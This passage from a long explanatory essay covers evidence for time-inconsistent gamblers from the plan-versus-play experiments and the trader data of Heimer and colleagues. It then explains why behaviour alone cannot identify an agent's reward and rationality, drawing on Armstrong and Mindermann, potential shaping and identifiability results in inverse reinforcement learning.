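If moods hardly matter, and the 80 are inconsistent people while the 20 are consistent, the same people should revise when we repeat the experiment. Strack and Taubinsky check this using an earlier study of food choices, in which a person's tendency to switch to unhealthier food on one occasion correlated at 0.2 to 0.33 with the same tendency on another. Stable differences between people would then explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in revisions, which makes changing tastes a serious explanation, at least for food.

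Revisions still provide some evidence. Strack and Taubinsky doubt it is a coincidence that people in most studies revise towards whatever is more immediately gratifying, and they recommend updating cautiously on such results.

### Asking how much he cares

The objection works because a ranking doesn't show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Strack and Taubinsky's solution is to "price out" the options by asking at each date what the person would give up to get the one he prefers.

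Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, he would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, he would then pay 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 for the healthy snack, whereas a time-consistent person would still pay $1 on average. Changing tastes could explain his rankings of the snacks, but not these prices.

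This requires the person to value snacks and money separately, and hunger must not change what money is worth to him. The analyst must also know how his utility depends on money, which is easy for small sums if each dollar matters about equally. Strack and Taubinsky suggest having him pay the price far enough in the future that he is unlikely to learn anything about its value between the two dates.

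Money is an awkward price for gamblers because the bets are also in money. To C, an extra dollar is worth more when he is level than when he is already $1 up. We could ask for minutes of a dull task next month instead. Suppose the gambler subtracts 0.01 units from the value of the gamble for each minute.

At the entrance, N would agree to about 16 minutes to secure a plan that has him play on after a win instead of leaving. Once he has won, he would agree to about 32 minutes to be allowed to leave. C would agree to about 15 minutes at the entrance to secure leaving after a win, and 29 minutes after winning. C's first figure is half his second because he wins half the time. If his tastes varied, his first figure would be half the average of his later ones.

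The test still works if N sometimes sticks to his plan. Suppose he does so on one winning evening in ten, and on the other nine he would do 32 minutes of the task to leave. To be consistent with the 16 minutes he offered at the entrance, he would have to be willing to do more than ten hours of the task to stay on the tenth evening. We couldn't rule this out from rankings alone, but if we measure his preferences in minutes of the task, we can ask him how many he would do to stay.

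### Traders who revise their limits

Heimer and colleagues published their study of plans and play in the *American Economic Review* in 2025. The figures below come from their 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings. Earlier experiments had disagreed about whether people plan to bet more after gains or after losses, and Heimer and colleagues point out that those experiments either forced people to gamble or let them revise their plans.

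The field data come from 187,521 traders in over 150 countries who used an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015. Most were betting on currencies with borrowed money. To open a position, a trader had to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which the brokerage would close it automatically. The trader could later move the limits or close the position by hand, and the brokerage recorded all of this.

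Heimer and colleagues call a plan "loss-exit" if the loss limit is closer to the purchase price than the gain limit, and "gain-exit" if the loss limit is further away. N makes a loss-exit plan but follows a gain-exit strategy when he plays. 46% of traders usually chose loss-exit plans, 32% usually chose gain-exit plans, and 22% usually kept the two limits at equal distances, which was the brokerage's default. The difference is smaller for positions than for traders, as 39% of positions were opened with loss-exit limits and 34% with gain-exit limits.

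When a position was losing, traders most often revised their plan by moving the loss limit further away. When it was winning, they most often closed it by hand before it reached the gain limit. After allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.94 percentage points larger than its loss limit, and closed with a loss limit 5.46 points larger than its gain limit. In simulations, the initial limits implied returns with a skewness of +0.3, but traders' actual returns had a skewness of −3.29.

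This looks like N's behaviour on a very large scale, but a time-consistent trader could also have produced much of it. Traders knew the limits weren't binding, and prices and news may have changed what they expected a currency to do. Heimer and colleagues argue that news had little time to matter, since the median position lasted only 3.6 hours, but currency traders can learn a lot in that time. They also concede that, without data on traders' beliefs, they can't rule out overconfidence. The revisions they report are only the most common ones, so they don't meet the requirement that a ranking always reverse.

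### Plans and play in the experiment

The experiments remove most of these difficulties by using a fair coin with known odds. They involved 2,621 people, including 295 in the main experiment, whom Heimer and colleagues randomly assigned to three groups. One group of 97 was offered the single 50-cent bet described earlier. A second group of 99 was offered the series of up to 26 bets, with an endowment of $13, and made decisions as they went along. The remaining 99 were offered the same series but first had to set a loss limit and a gain limit. If they entered, the experiment stopped them automatically when they reached either limit, so they had good reason to state the limits they wanted.

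Of the 94 people in this last group who entered, 84% had set loss-exit limits and 7% had set gain-exit limits. Their average gain limit was $7.99 and their average loss limit was $4.20. Most of them therefore planned in the same direction as N. However, N plans to leave the two-round casino after a single loss, and few of them would have left that early.

The people who decided as they went along were instead 18.9 percentage points less likely to continue after winning the first bet than after losing it. Under the limits the other group set, people would be 3.2 points *more* likely to continue after a win, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between plans and play was therefore 22.1 points after the first bet and 38.6 by the third round. It shrank later, as the first result mattered less.

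Under the planned limits, people would have lost money 48.6% of the time and won 39.5%. People who decided as they went lost 35.8% of the time and won 48.1%, because they tended to accept small gains and try to recover their losses.

Different people supplied the plans and the play, so the researchers never observed anyone breaking a plan. This doesn't matter if tastes stayed the same during the session. A time-consistent person would then do exactly what he planned, and since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, plans in one group should match play in the other on average, however much individuals differ. But more people entered when they could set limits, so the two sets of players might not have been alike. Heimer and colleagues checked this by randomly removing people with loss-exit plans until the proportions entering were equal, and the outcome distributions still differed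 significantly.

Since neither group was unanimous, Strack and Taubinsky's objection still applies in principle if tastes changed, but it is much less plausible here than it is for traders. The changes would have to be large and happen within the roughly nine minutes the study took, with no news and no uncertainty about the odds. People might have got bored or started to enjoy themselves, but it is hard to see why boredom would set in mostly after wins and enjoyment mostly after losses.

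The way the researchers asked for plans is a more serious concern. Setting limits makes people think about their total winnings, whereas deciding one bet at a time draws attention to the last result. In a separate study of 160 people, Heimer and colleagues asked for limits only after the first bet. Both winners and losers set gain limits well above their loss limits, so they still favoured loss-exit plans after seeing a result. The gap between plans and behaviour might therefore depend on how people make the decision as well as when they make it.

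However, a naive gambler would also fit this result. With many rounds left, he can make a new loss-exit plan after every bet. If the experimenter then enforces the new plan, the gambler never gets the chance to break it.

Another 149 people came closer to providing both kinds of data. They set limits knowing that the experiment had a 50% chance of enforcing them, then learned that it wouldn't. Of those who reached a limit, 80.7% chose to carry on rather than stop. A time-consistent explanation is still possible if those who stopped wanted to stop more than four times as strongly as the rest wanted to continue. Participants could stop only at a limit, so the study could detect people playing longer than planned but not people leaving early with a gain. A growing taste for the game could explain why people play longer than planned without explaining why they leave early.

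### Which theories fit both halves

Heimer and colleagues also compare theories that might explain their results, looking for one that predicts four things: people accept a series of fair bets more readily than a single bet, plan to follow a loss-exit strategy, actually follow a gain-exit strategy, and enter more readily if they can bind themselves.

| Theory | Prediction for a series of fair bets |
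|---|---|
| Expected utility with a concave utility | Stays out |
| Extra weight on the present | Stays out, and leaves as soon as possible if forced to enter |
| Probability weighting without a reference point | Enters with a loss-exit plan, but departs from it in much the same way after gains and losses |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Enters with a loss-exit plan, then plays in a gain-exit way |

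Only cumulative prospect theory fits all four. It needs probability weighting to produce the loss-exit plan, and a value function that curves in opposite directions for gains and losses to produce the way people depart from that plan. A related theory, in which people don't foresee that their reference point will move, predicts that they stop earlier than planned by the same amount whether winning or losing.

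This section compares predicted patterns, and some prospect-theory gamblers don't fit them either. With a more flexible weighting function, certain parameter values lead a gambler to plan a gain-exit strategy but then follow a loss-exit one.

The expected-utility maximiser in the comparison is also easier to rule out than C, who does accept a series of fair bets. Most people made the opposite plan to C's, which is the evidence against him. We could replace him with an agent whose utility is convex for gains and concave for losses. This agent would make a loss-exit plan and carry it out, so he would match the people who set limits but not those who decided as they went along.

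### Paying to be held to a plan

A gambler can break a stated plan without penalty, but he has a reason to state it honestly if the casino will enforce it. Suppose the casino pays each gambler a penny to choose a binding plan. N accepts and chooses to leave after a loss and play on after a win. C accepts and chooses to leave after a win and play on after a loss, which is what both gamblers do when they are not bound. Binding therefore reverses N's behavior and leaves C's unchanged, so we can tell them apart by their choices without relying on anything they say.

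We can't tell them apart by asking what they would *pay* to be bound:

| Gambler | Enters if he can't bind himself | Enters if he can | Most he would pay to bind himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| A sophisticated gambler with N's tastes | No | Yes | About 12 cents |
| C | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

N expects to follow his plan and C will follow his, so neither sees any value in enforcement. The sophisticated gambler will enter only with enforcement, and would pay up to about 12 cents for it if he counts the fee as part of the evening's losses or winnings.

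Someone who pays to be bound must therefore expect to break his plan. Someone who won't pay might be consistent, might expect his tastes to change and want to keep his options open, or might be naive like N, who is as inconsistent as anyone in the table. Strack and Taubinsky warn that a wish for flexibility can hide inconsistency, and that careless choices can make consistent people appear to want commitment. They also show that data on revisions and commitment, even together, don't determine how inconsistent someone is.

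One advantage of commitment as evidence is that changing tastes can't explain why binding limits would attract more people. A time-consistent agent can always carry out a plan himself, so binding him to it can't make him keener to enter. If his tastes might change, binding him should make him less keen.

In the experiments, they did attract more people:

| Experiment | Entered without limits | Entered with binding limits | Entered with non-binding limits |
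|---|---|---|---|
| 50-cent bets | 81.8% | 94.9% | – |
| 10-cent bets | 85.0% | 93.5% | 92.6% |
| 10-cent bets, not described as coming from an endowment | 67.2% | 79.1% | – |

Heimer and colleagues take the difference between the first two columns as evidence that some people know they will break their plans. They also tested several other explanations. Telling people that no strategy could change their average winnings made almost no difference to how many entered. Asking for the limits after people had decided to enter also made little difference, though it should have removed any feeling that the effort of planning would be wasted if they didn't enter. People also didn't find the version with limits any simpler.

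The last column of the table makes their interpretation less certain, though, because limits that the experiment didn't enforce attracted almost as many people as limits that it did. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", meaning that people know they need help but overestimate how much a non-binding limit will help them. Alternatively, people may find a gamble more appealing once they have set limits for it, whether or not they expect to break them. If so, the extra entrants may not have wanted to be bound.

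Charging for enforcement would help settle this. The experimenter could let everyone set limits and then ask what they would pay to make the limits binding. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations, some sophisticated prospect-theory gamblers would pay as much as 1.66 times the stake of a single bet, which would be 83 cents in the main experiment. Neither N nor a person who merely likes having limits would pay anything to have them enforced.

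## Why behaviour alone cannot fix both rewards and rationality

The tests that separated gambler N from gambler C relied on the assumptions that C maximises expected utility, that his reward has a certain form, and that a gambler who states a plan means it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions like these, an observer can predict the gambler perfectly and still be unable to rule out any reward.

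### Any reward fits any behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a person is a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The decision rule p, which they call a planner, takes a reward function and returns a policy π, which lists what the person does in every situation. The observer sees only the policy, and a pair is compatible with it if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so watching for longer can't teach him anything more.

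Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For any policy π and any reward R, there is a rule p with p(R) = π.
- For any rule p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the rule that returns π for every reward. Then p(R) = π for the R we picked. The second part follows from what it means for a rule to be able to produce a policy.

In the fair two-round casino, N enters, leaves after a win and plays on after a loss. A rule prescribing these choices matches his record whether we say that he has C's utility or that he would rather lose money than win it.

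Observing the gambler in more casinos doesn't help, because the description of a situation can include the odds, the number of rounds, everything that has happened so far and a question from an experimenter. Stating a plan, choosing between two lottery tickets and agreeing to 16 minutes of a dull task are all actions, so the theorem covers all the kinds of data we have used.

The same gap appears if the observer reasons with probabilities. To update on a record, he needs to know how likely it is under each reward:

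P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all rules p.

The term P(p) is how likely he thought each rule was to begin with, and he can't get it from the record. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

### Why a helper could lose half of what is at stake

Suppose a helper has to act for the gambler without knowing his reward. The helper's regret is how much less true reward the gambler gets than he would from the best choices. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a lower bound on the worst-case regret of a robot whose reward signal may be corrupted in any way. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to inferring rewards from behaviour.

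The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Write V(h) for the average total reward under R if the helper follows policy h. Under −R, the total is −V(h). The helper's regret is therefore

max V − V(h) if the true reward is R

V(h) − min V if the true reward is −R,

where max V and min V are the best and worst totals that any policy could achieve under R. The two regrets add up to max V − min V whatever the helper does, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Now take R to be the reward with the widest gap between best and worst. That gap is the largest regret possible, and the helper risks at least half of it.

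*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small example with two states, only one of which carries a reward. If an agent doesn't know which state that is, it can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the possible reward.

This is a worst case, and it depends on treating −R as plausible. A helper who thinks the gambler is very unlikely to want the opposite of what he seems to want can expect to do much better. But the helper can't get that opinion from the gambler's behaviour, which is compatible with both R and −R.

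### Three degenerate explanations of one evening

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that anyone can write down for any policy without learning anything about the person. In the two-round casino they look like this, with the reward for playing given before the reward for leaving:

| Position | What N does | Indifferent rule | Greedy rule | Anti-greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
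| Entrance | Plays | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| $1 up after one round | Leaves | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |
| $1 down after one round | Plays | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |

The indifferent rule is the one from the proof. It produces N's play whatever the reward is, so the reward can be zero everywhere, which means the gambler wants nothing. The greedy rule picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The gambler gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever N does, so he is perfectly rational and wants only to behave as he does. The anti-greedy rule picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so this gambler always does what he least wants to do.

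The reward in the greedy explanation is built like our earlier reward for any record of play, but without the small penalty for delay, because a greedy agent never looks ahead.

We can also reverse a sensible explanation. Suppose we flip the sign of N's value function, so that the gambler prefers losing money to winning it. If we also give him a rule that flips the sign back before following N's procedure, he makes all of N's choices and states all of N's plans. This is a ridiculous account of a person, but the data can't rule it out.

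### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that choosing the simplest theory isn't enough to determine both an agent's rewards and its rationality from its behaviour.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument then takes two short steps:

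1. Any compatible pair gives us the policy, because we can apply the rule to the reward. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. The policy gives us each degenerate pair with a line or two of extra code. For the indifferent rule, we add "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero. For the greedy rule, we add "pick the action with the highest reward" and "give 1 for the action in the policy".

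The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest compatible pair of any kind. Reversing both parts of a pair also adds little length, since it takes only two minus signs. Reversing them again restores the original, so neither version can be much longer than the other.

How much longer is "slightly"? That depends on the programming language. In a perverse language, the single symbol 0 could stand for the explanation we think is right, and every other explanation could take millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann deal with this by calling a language reasonable if building a degenerate pair, or reversing a pair, adds at most some small number c to the length. Their claims then have different standings:

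| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some rule | Theorem |
| Some reward costs the helper at least half the largest regret | Theorem, if every reward is allowed |
| The degenerate pairs are within c of the shortest compatible pair | Theorem, for a reasonable language |
| A pair and its reverse differ in length by at most c | Theorem, for a reasonable language |
| Ordinary languages are reasonable, with a small c | Informal argument |
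| The pair we would judge correct is well above the minimum length | Conjecture |

Changing the complexity measure doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure also counts running time, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs the rule must have access to the reward's source code. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the rule also fails, because the indifferent rule comes with the simplest possible reward, and the greedy and anti-greedy rules are about as simple as rules can be.

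Three observations support the conjecture. First, an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of lottery choices in which many people violate expected utility, their subjects disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes and have not found one.

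These observations show that the correct pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complicated than the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might combine human wants with human biases.

Gambler N's record in the two-round casino, "play, leave, play", takes three binary digits to write down, one for each position. That is much shorter than a value function, a weighting function and instructions for making a new plan at every position. But the list grows as we add casinos, while the formulas stay the same length. Across all casinos, N's own calculation may well be the shortest program that produces his play, in which case the conjecture would be false for him.

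Even so, choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't reliably identify his reward. The indifferent rule can run N's calculation with his tastes built in, while the explanation treats him as wanting nothing. This explanation is within a few symbols of the correct one in length, and so is the reversed N who likes losing money. A small difference can matter if we use simplicity as a prior. If each extra binary digit halves an explanation's probability, ten extra digits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the theorems don't establish which explanation is shorter, and the answer can depend on the language we use to write them.

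*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, describes a theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could ever favour one theory over the other, but this does no harm, since physicists could use either to make the same predictions. Ambiguity about rewards can do harm because people may want to act on them. We would predict the same behaviour from N and his reverse, but a helper would try to make money for one and lose it for the other.

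### What this means for N and C

We were able to make progress because our original question compared only two decision rules, while the theorem allows every conceivable one. If N's rival must maximise the expected utility of his final winnings, then some behaviour is impossible for him, including N's behaviour across casinos.

If we let the rule vary, we can explain away every failure. The imitator matches N in the two-round casino but accepts a single $1 bet with a 55% chance of winning, which N refuses. The bet is worth 0.55 − 0.45 × 1.03 = +0.087 to the imitator and −0.032 to N.

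We can make the imitator match N without changing his reward by adding a clause to his rule that multiplies losses by 1.4 when the casino offers only one bet. The bet is then worth about −0.10 to him, so he refuses it. With the more exact figure of 1.398, he switches at the same odds as N. One plausible explanation for the clause is that a man with only one bet has no chance to win his money back, so he might feel a loss more keenly.

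The imitator also fails the ticket test. He values a ticket with the same chances as his own play in the fair casino at +0.189, so he should take it, but N refuses. To match N, we add a clause saying that he distrusts tickets. He also plans to leave after a win, while N says he will play on, so we add that he misstates his plans. With enough clauses he matches N in all the behaviour observed so far, but his reward hasn't changed and still gives far too little value to N's second dollar of winnings.

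Simplicity helps with this problem, because each clause makes the imitator's description longer, while N's formulas predict all these results with the same three numbers. An observer with data from many casinos could reasonably prefer N's calculation to an imitator with many added clauses. But he can't use simplicity to decide which parts of N's calculation are wants and which are mistakes.

Probability weighting, for example, could be a taste, as Barberis treats it, or an error in handling probabilities, and both views predict the same behaviour from N. But if it is an error, N would be better off at home, because he wouldn't enter a fair casino without it. If it is a taste, he has good reason to enter, and his mistake is failing to follow his plan.

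### Assumptions that can fill the gap

*Normative assumptions*, another essay on this framework, defines a normative assumption as any assumption that separates two pairs with the same policy. Observation can't establish such an assumption, so we have to judge it by whether it gives a sensible account of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational, and often agree in these judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity.

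#### Limits on the reward

Assuming that more money is better rules out the reversed N, and that assumption is hard to dispute in a casino. But it doesn't identify N's reward, because the first part of Theorem 1 applies to each remaining reward separately, so every increasing utility is still compatible with N's record under some rule.

A stronger approach is to watch people do tasks where we already know what they want, learn their decision rule, and then use it to infer their rewards elsewhere. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents moving around a grid. Some planned optimally and others had biases, such as naive hyperbolic discounting or overconfidence. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning and used it to infer their rewards. They then measured how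 much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred reward:

| Treatment of the decision rule | All agents | Naive agents without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assume it is optimal | 67.0% | 86.4% |
| Assume it is optimal with random errors | 79.7% | 74.4% |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 91.1% |
| Learn it together with the rewards, starting from an optimal rule | 86.4% | 87.5% |
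| Learn it together with the rewards, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume it is optimal, and calculate without the network's approximation | 71.9% | 96.1% |

We'd expect the 2.6% from the theorem, since a learner with no information about how well people plan has no basis for choosing the right reward. Learning the rule from known rewards did best on average, but the last row shows that for naive agents, the wrong rule calculated accurately did better than a learned rule calculated roughly. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would need to combine learning with what we already know about human biases.

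In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a system on many examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward. It learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how the agent chooses. They prove that with enough data the method does as well as the information in the behaviour allows, however irrational the behaviour is. Any new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples, and someone has to supply the correct rewards, which take the place of an assumption about the agent's rationality.

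Such labels would be difficult to produce for gamblers. We could offer a single prize and assume that the gambler wants to win it, but then N and C would both maximise their chance of winning. N's weighting function changes the probabilities without changing their order, so he would never break his plan. To reveal the weighting, we would need at least three outcomes, and we would have to know how much he values the middle one compared with the others, which is part of what we were trying to find out.

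#### Limits on the decision rule

The most common assumption is that people maximise their reward. Rawat and Rust describe it as the shared starting point of inverse reinforcement learning and the corresponding branch of econometrics. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that this assumption leaves some ambiguity about the reward even when it is true. We have also seen how it would mislead us about N.

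When they have no known rewards, Shah and colleagues use two weaker assumptions. The first is that people plan in the same way in similar tasks, and the second is that people are close to optimal. The first would rule out a special clause for one-round casinos, although people may well have different habits in different tasks. It can't rule out someone who consistently does the opposite of what he wants, so they need the second. But the second favours C over N. On a record from the fair two-round casino, C is exactly optimal for his reward and N isn't, so an observer who prefers explanations closer to optimal will choose C.

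Recent work tends to allow one specific departure from optimality and estimate its size. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that a person always has the same reward but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. They fitted their model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. In episodes not used for fitting, the model correctly predicted the next action 64.7% of the time for crossing and 71.8% for overtaking, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

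Better predictions are evidence that the model describes behaviour well, but they can't show that it has divided the behaviour correctly into reward and foresight. Kim and colleagues also found that their measures of foresight were correlated with participants' answers to questionnaires on anxiety and impulsivity. This correlation is better evidence for the division because the questionnaires are separate from the task, though it still relies on taking the answers at face value.

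Other researchers have done the same for different limits. In *More than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) correctly infer, from fewer than 100 steps, how quickly a simulated person forgets. Their simulated people follow the assumed type of rule, so this shows that the method works when the assumption is true. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) estimate biases in what people pay attention to. A similar method for gamblers would assume prospect theory and naivety, then estimate α, δ and λ. Laboratory evidence on how people value lotteries supports the weighting function, but whether weighting is a mistake would remain a matter of judgement.

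*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives fairly optimistic evidence about how accurate the rule has to be. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including a test with real human demonstrations, small errors in the rule didn't lead to large errors in the reward. This holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarzer and colleagues cite a result that tiny errors can be disastrous when actions vary continuously. Neither finding is very reassuring about N and C, whose rules aren't close.

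If we could look inside the agent, a fairly simple assumption might be enough to identify its reward. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a program that searches an agent's code for one part that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it reports the first part as the reward. This could work even if the reward were far more complicated than the search program. The search would work on a computer simulation of N written with these two parts, but nobody has the equivalent code for a human gambler.

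#### People's own reports of error

We could also ask people when they think they have made a mistake. *Normative assumptions* considers a man who receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and who says he is happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If we assume that his stated regret is accurate, he prefers the sword. We still don't know whether he is rational, because he might have wanted to lie about his preference and failed. If he can also influence which gift he gets, and he keeps trying to get the sword, the simplest explanation is that he wants it and acts sensibly. Simplicity helps once we have decided to trust what he says, but he might not be honest if the iPhone came from a relative who was listening.

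Some experimental evidence supports using such reports. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which standard axioms of choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who violated an axiom they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom, which suggests they saw the original choices as mistakes.

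They may also have been responding to how the experimenters presented the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether people violate axioms by mistake or on purpose, and that the main approaches all involve some education or "preaching". An alternative is to confront people with their inconsistent choices. If they understand the conflict but keep their choices, it is harder to say that they were wrong by their own standards.

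N's answer also depends on when we ask him. At the entrance, he would say that playing on after a loss is a mistake, but once he has lost, he would say that leaving is a mistake. Asking after the evening is over doesn't solve this, because a man who has just lost $2 may regret his luck rather than his decision, and C loses $2 as often as N does.

We could adapt Nielsen and Rehbeck's method by asking N whether he wants his plans and his play to match, then showing him that they don't. If he keeps his plan, we have some reason to treat his play as the mistake. If he changes his plan to match his play, he has accepted the behaviour that made him look like C.

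## What stays ambiguous when the decision rule is known

If the observer knows which decision rule the gambler follows, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem no longer arises, because the observer doesn't have to consider rules that turn any reward into any behaviour. The observer can work backwards from the behaviour to the reward, but will usually find several rewards that fit.

### Rewards that a time-consistent agent can't reveal

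Take a man who spends each evening at home or at the casino, and decides each evening where to spend the next one. He is time-consistent, and a reward one evening away is worth 0.9 of the same reward now. Here are two reward functions he might have:

| Where he is | What he does | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino | Stays | 1 | 0 |
| Casino | Leaves for home | 0 | −10 |
| Home | Sets off for the casino | 0 | 9 |
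| Home | Stays | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the first reward, the agent enjoys being at the casino. With the second, he gets nothing from being there, but he loves setting off for it and hates leaving. Either way, he goes to the casino at the first opportunity and never leaves. Under both rewards, he prefers setting off to staying home by 0.4, and once at the casino, he prefers staying to leaving by 1.9.

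We get the second reward from the first by potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the example, Φ is 10 at the casino and 0 at home. Whatever the man does, the potential he gains on reaching a state cancels against the potential he loses at the next step. The value of every plan that starts in state s therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s), and his ranking of plans doesn't change.

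Two of our earlier changes to the rewards were potential shaping. We added a fixed reward for every dollar of winnings in a fair casino, which is shaping with Φ = −x. We also replaced a reward b for each round played with an extra bx²/h² in the utility of final winnings, which is shaping with Φ = −bx²/h².

### What noisy choices add

If the man always takes his best option, each choice tells the observer only which option is better. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain that very little can then be said about the reward. The observer learns more if the man sometimes takes the worse option, provided he does so less often when it is much worse. The usual model is

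P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/η) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/η), summed over all actions b,

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing, and η is the amount of noise. The logarithm of the odds between two actions, multiplied by η, is the difference between their values.

Suppose gambler C chooses this way in the fair two-round casino, with η = 0.2. After a win, leaving is worth 1 to him and playing on is worth 0.707, so he leaves 81% of the time. An observer who knows η can calculate the difference of 0.293 from the 81%. If C chose without noise, the observer would know only that the difference was positive. An observer who doesn't know η can still compare how strong C's preferences are at different positions.

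Knowing the decision rule helps a lot, but it still doesn't tell us whether the gambler would rather win money or lose it. Suppose another time-consistent man values losing $2 at 2.30, losing $1 at 0.80, winning $1 at −1 and winning $2 at −2.59. His utility is C's minus 2 for every dollar won and plus 2 for every dollar lost. He makes every choice exactly as often as C does, yet he would rather lose money than win it. Unlike with the reversed N, we didn't have to reverse his decision rule. In a fair casino, nothing he does can change his average winnings, so his play doesn't reveal whether he wants them to be high or low. A longer evening or a different set of fair bets doesn't help.

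Cao and colleagues show that, in general, observed behaviour leaves n degrees of freedom in the reward function, where n is the number of states. With k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer has only n(k − 1) independent numbers. They prove that for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

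If he sets every value to zero, the reward for an action is η times the logarithm of its probability. For C after a win, this gives −0.042 for leaving and −0.334 for playing on. A man with this reward never needs to look ahead, because the actions he usually takes are the ones that reward him most. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that searching among rewards of this kind is equivalent to fitting the choice probabilities directly, so the reward adds no information to what was already in the behaviour.

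### How economists choose one reward

Econometricians reached the same result through dynamic discrete choice, a family of models of people who make a series of decisions. In these models, people don't make mistakes, but each option's value includes a small random shock, such as the effect of a passing mood, that the person sees and the observer doesn't. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that when these shocks follow the standard distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as in the noisy model above. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two rewards produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping.

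Economists usually remove the ambiguity by choosing one action in each state, the anchor, and assuming that they know its reward. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. If the anchor's reward is zero, Kang's proof finds the others in three steps:

1. The log odds give the difference in value between each action and the anchor.
2. The value of each state satisfies V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − η log P(anchor | s), where s′ is the state that follows the anchor. This gives one linear equation per state, and together they have a single solution.
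3. Subtracting the value of what comes next from the value of each action leaves its immediate reward.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit the preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". Kang's description holds for fitting the data, but a wrong anchor can still produce wrong predictions.

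For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that sets the reward for stopping to zero for readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any time. If we treat leaving the casino the same way, playing on must have a reward of −0.293 after a win and +0.351 after a loss to fit C's noisy play in the fair casino, and these rewards fit it perfectly. But if the chance of winning rises to 75%, this model predicts that C will still play on only 19% of the time after a win, because it has no reward that depends on the result of the last bet. He would actually play on 58% of the time. It may be reasonable to assume that giving up on a story is worth the same whenever a reader does it, but leaving a casino with $2 isn't worth the same as leaving with nothing.

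Some machine-learning methods try to learn the division between reward and potential from the data instead. Kang shows that one prominent method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can do this only under strict conditions. For example, the reward can't depend on the action, and each action must always lead to the same next state, which rules out gambling.

### Watching him in more than one environment

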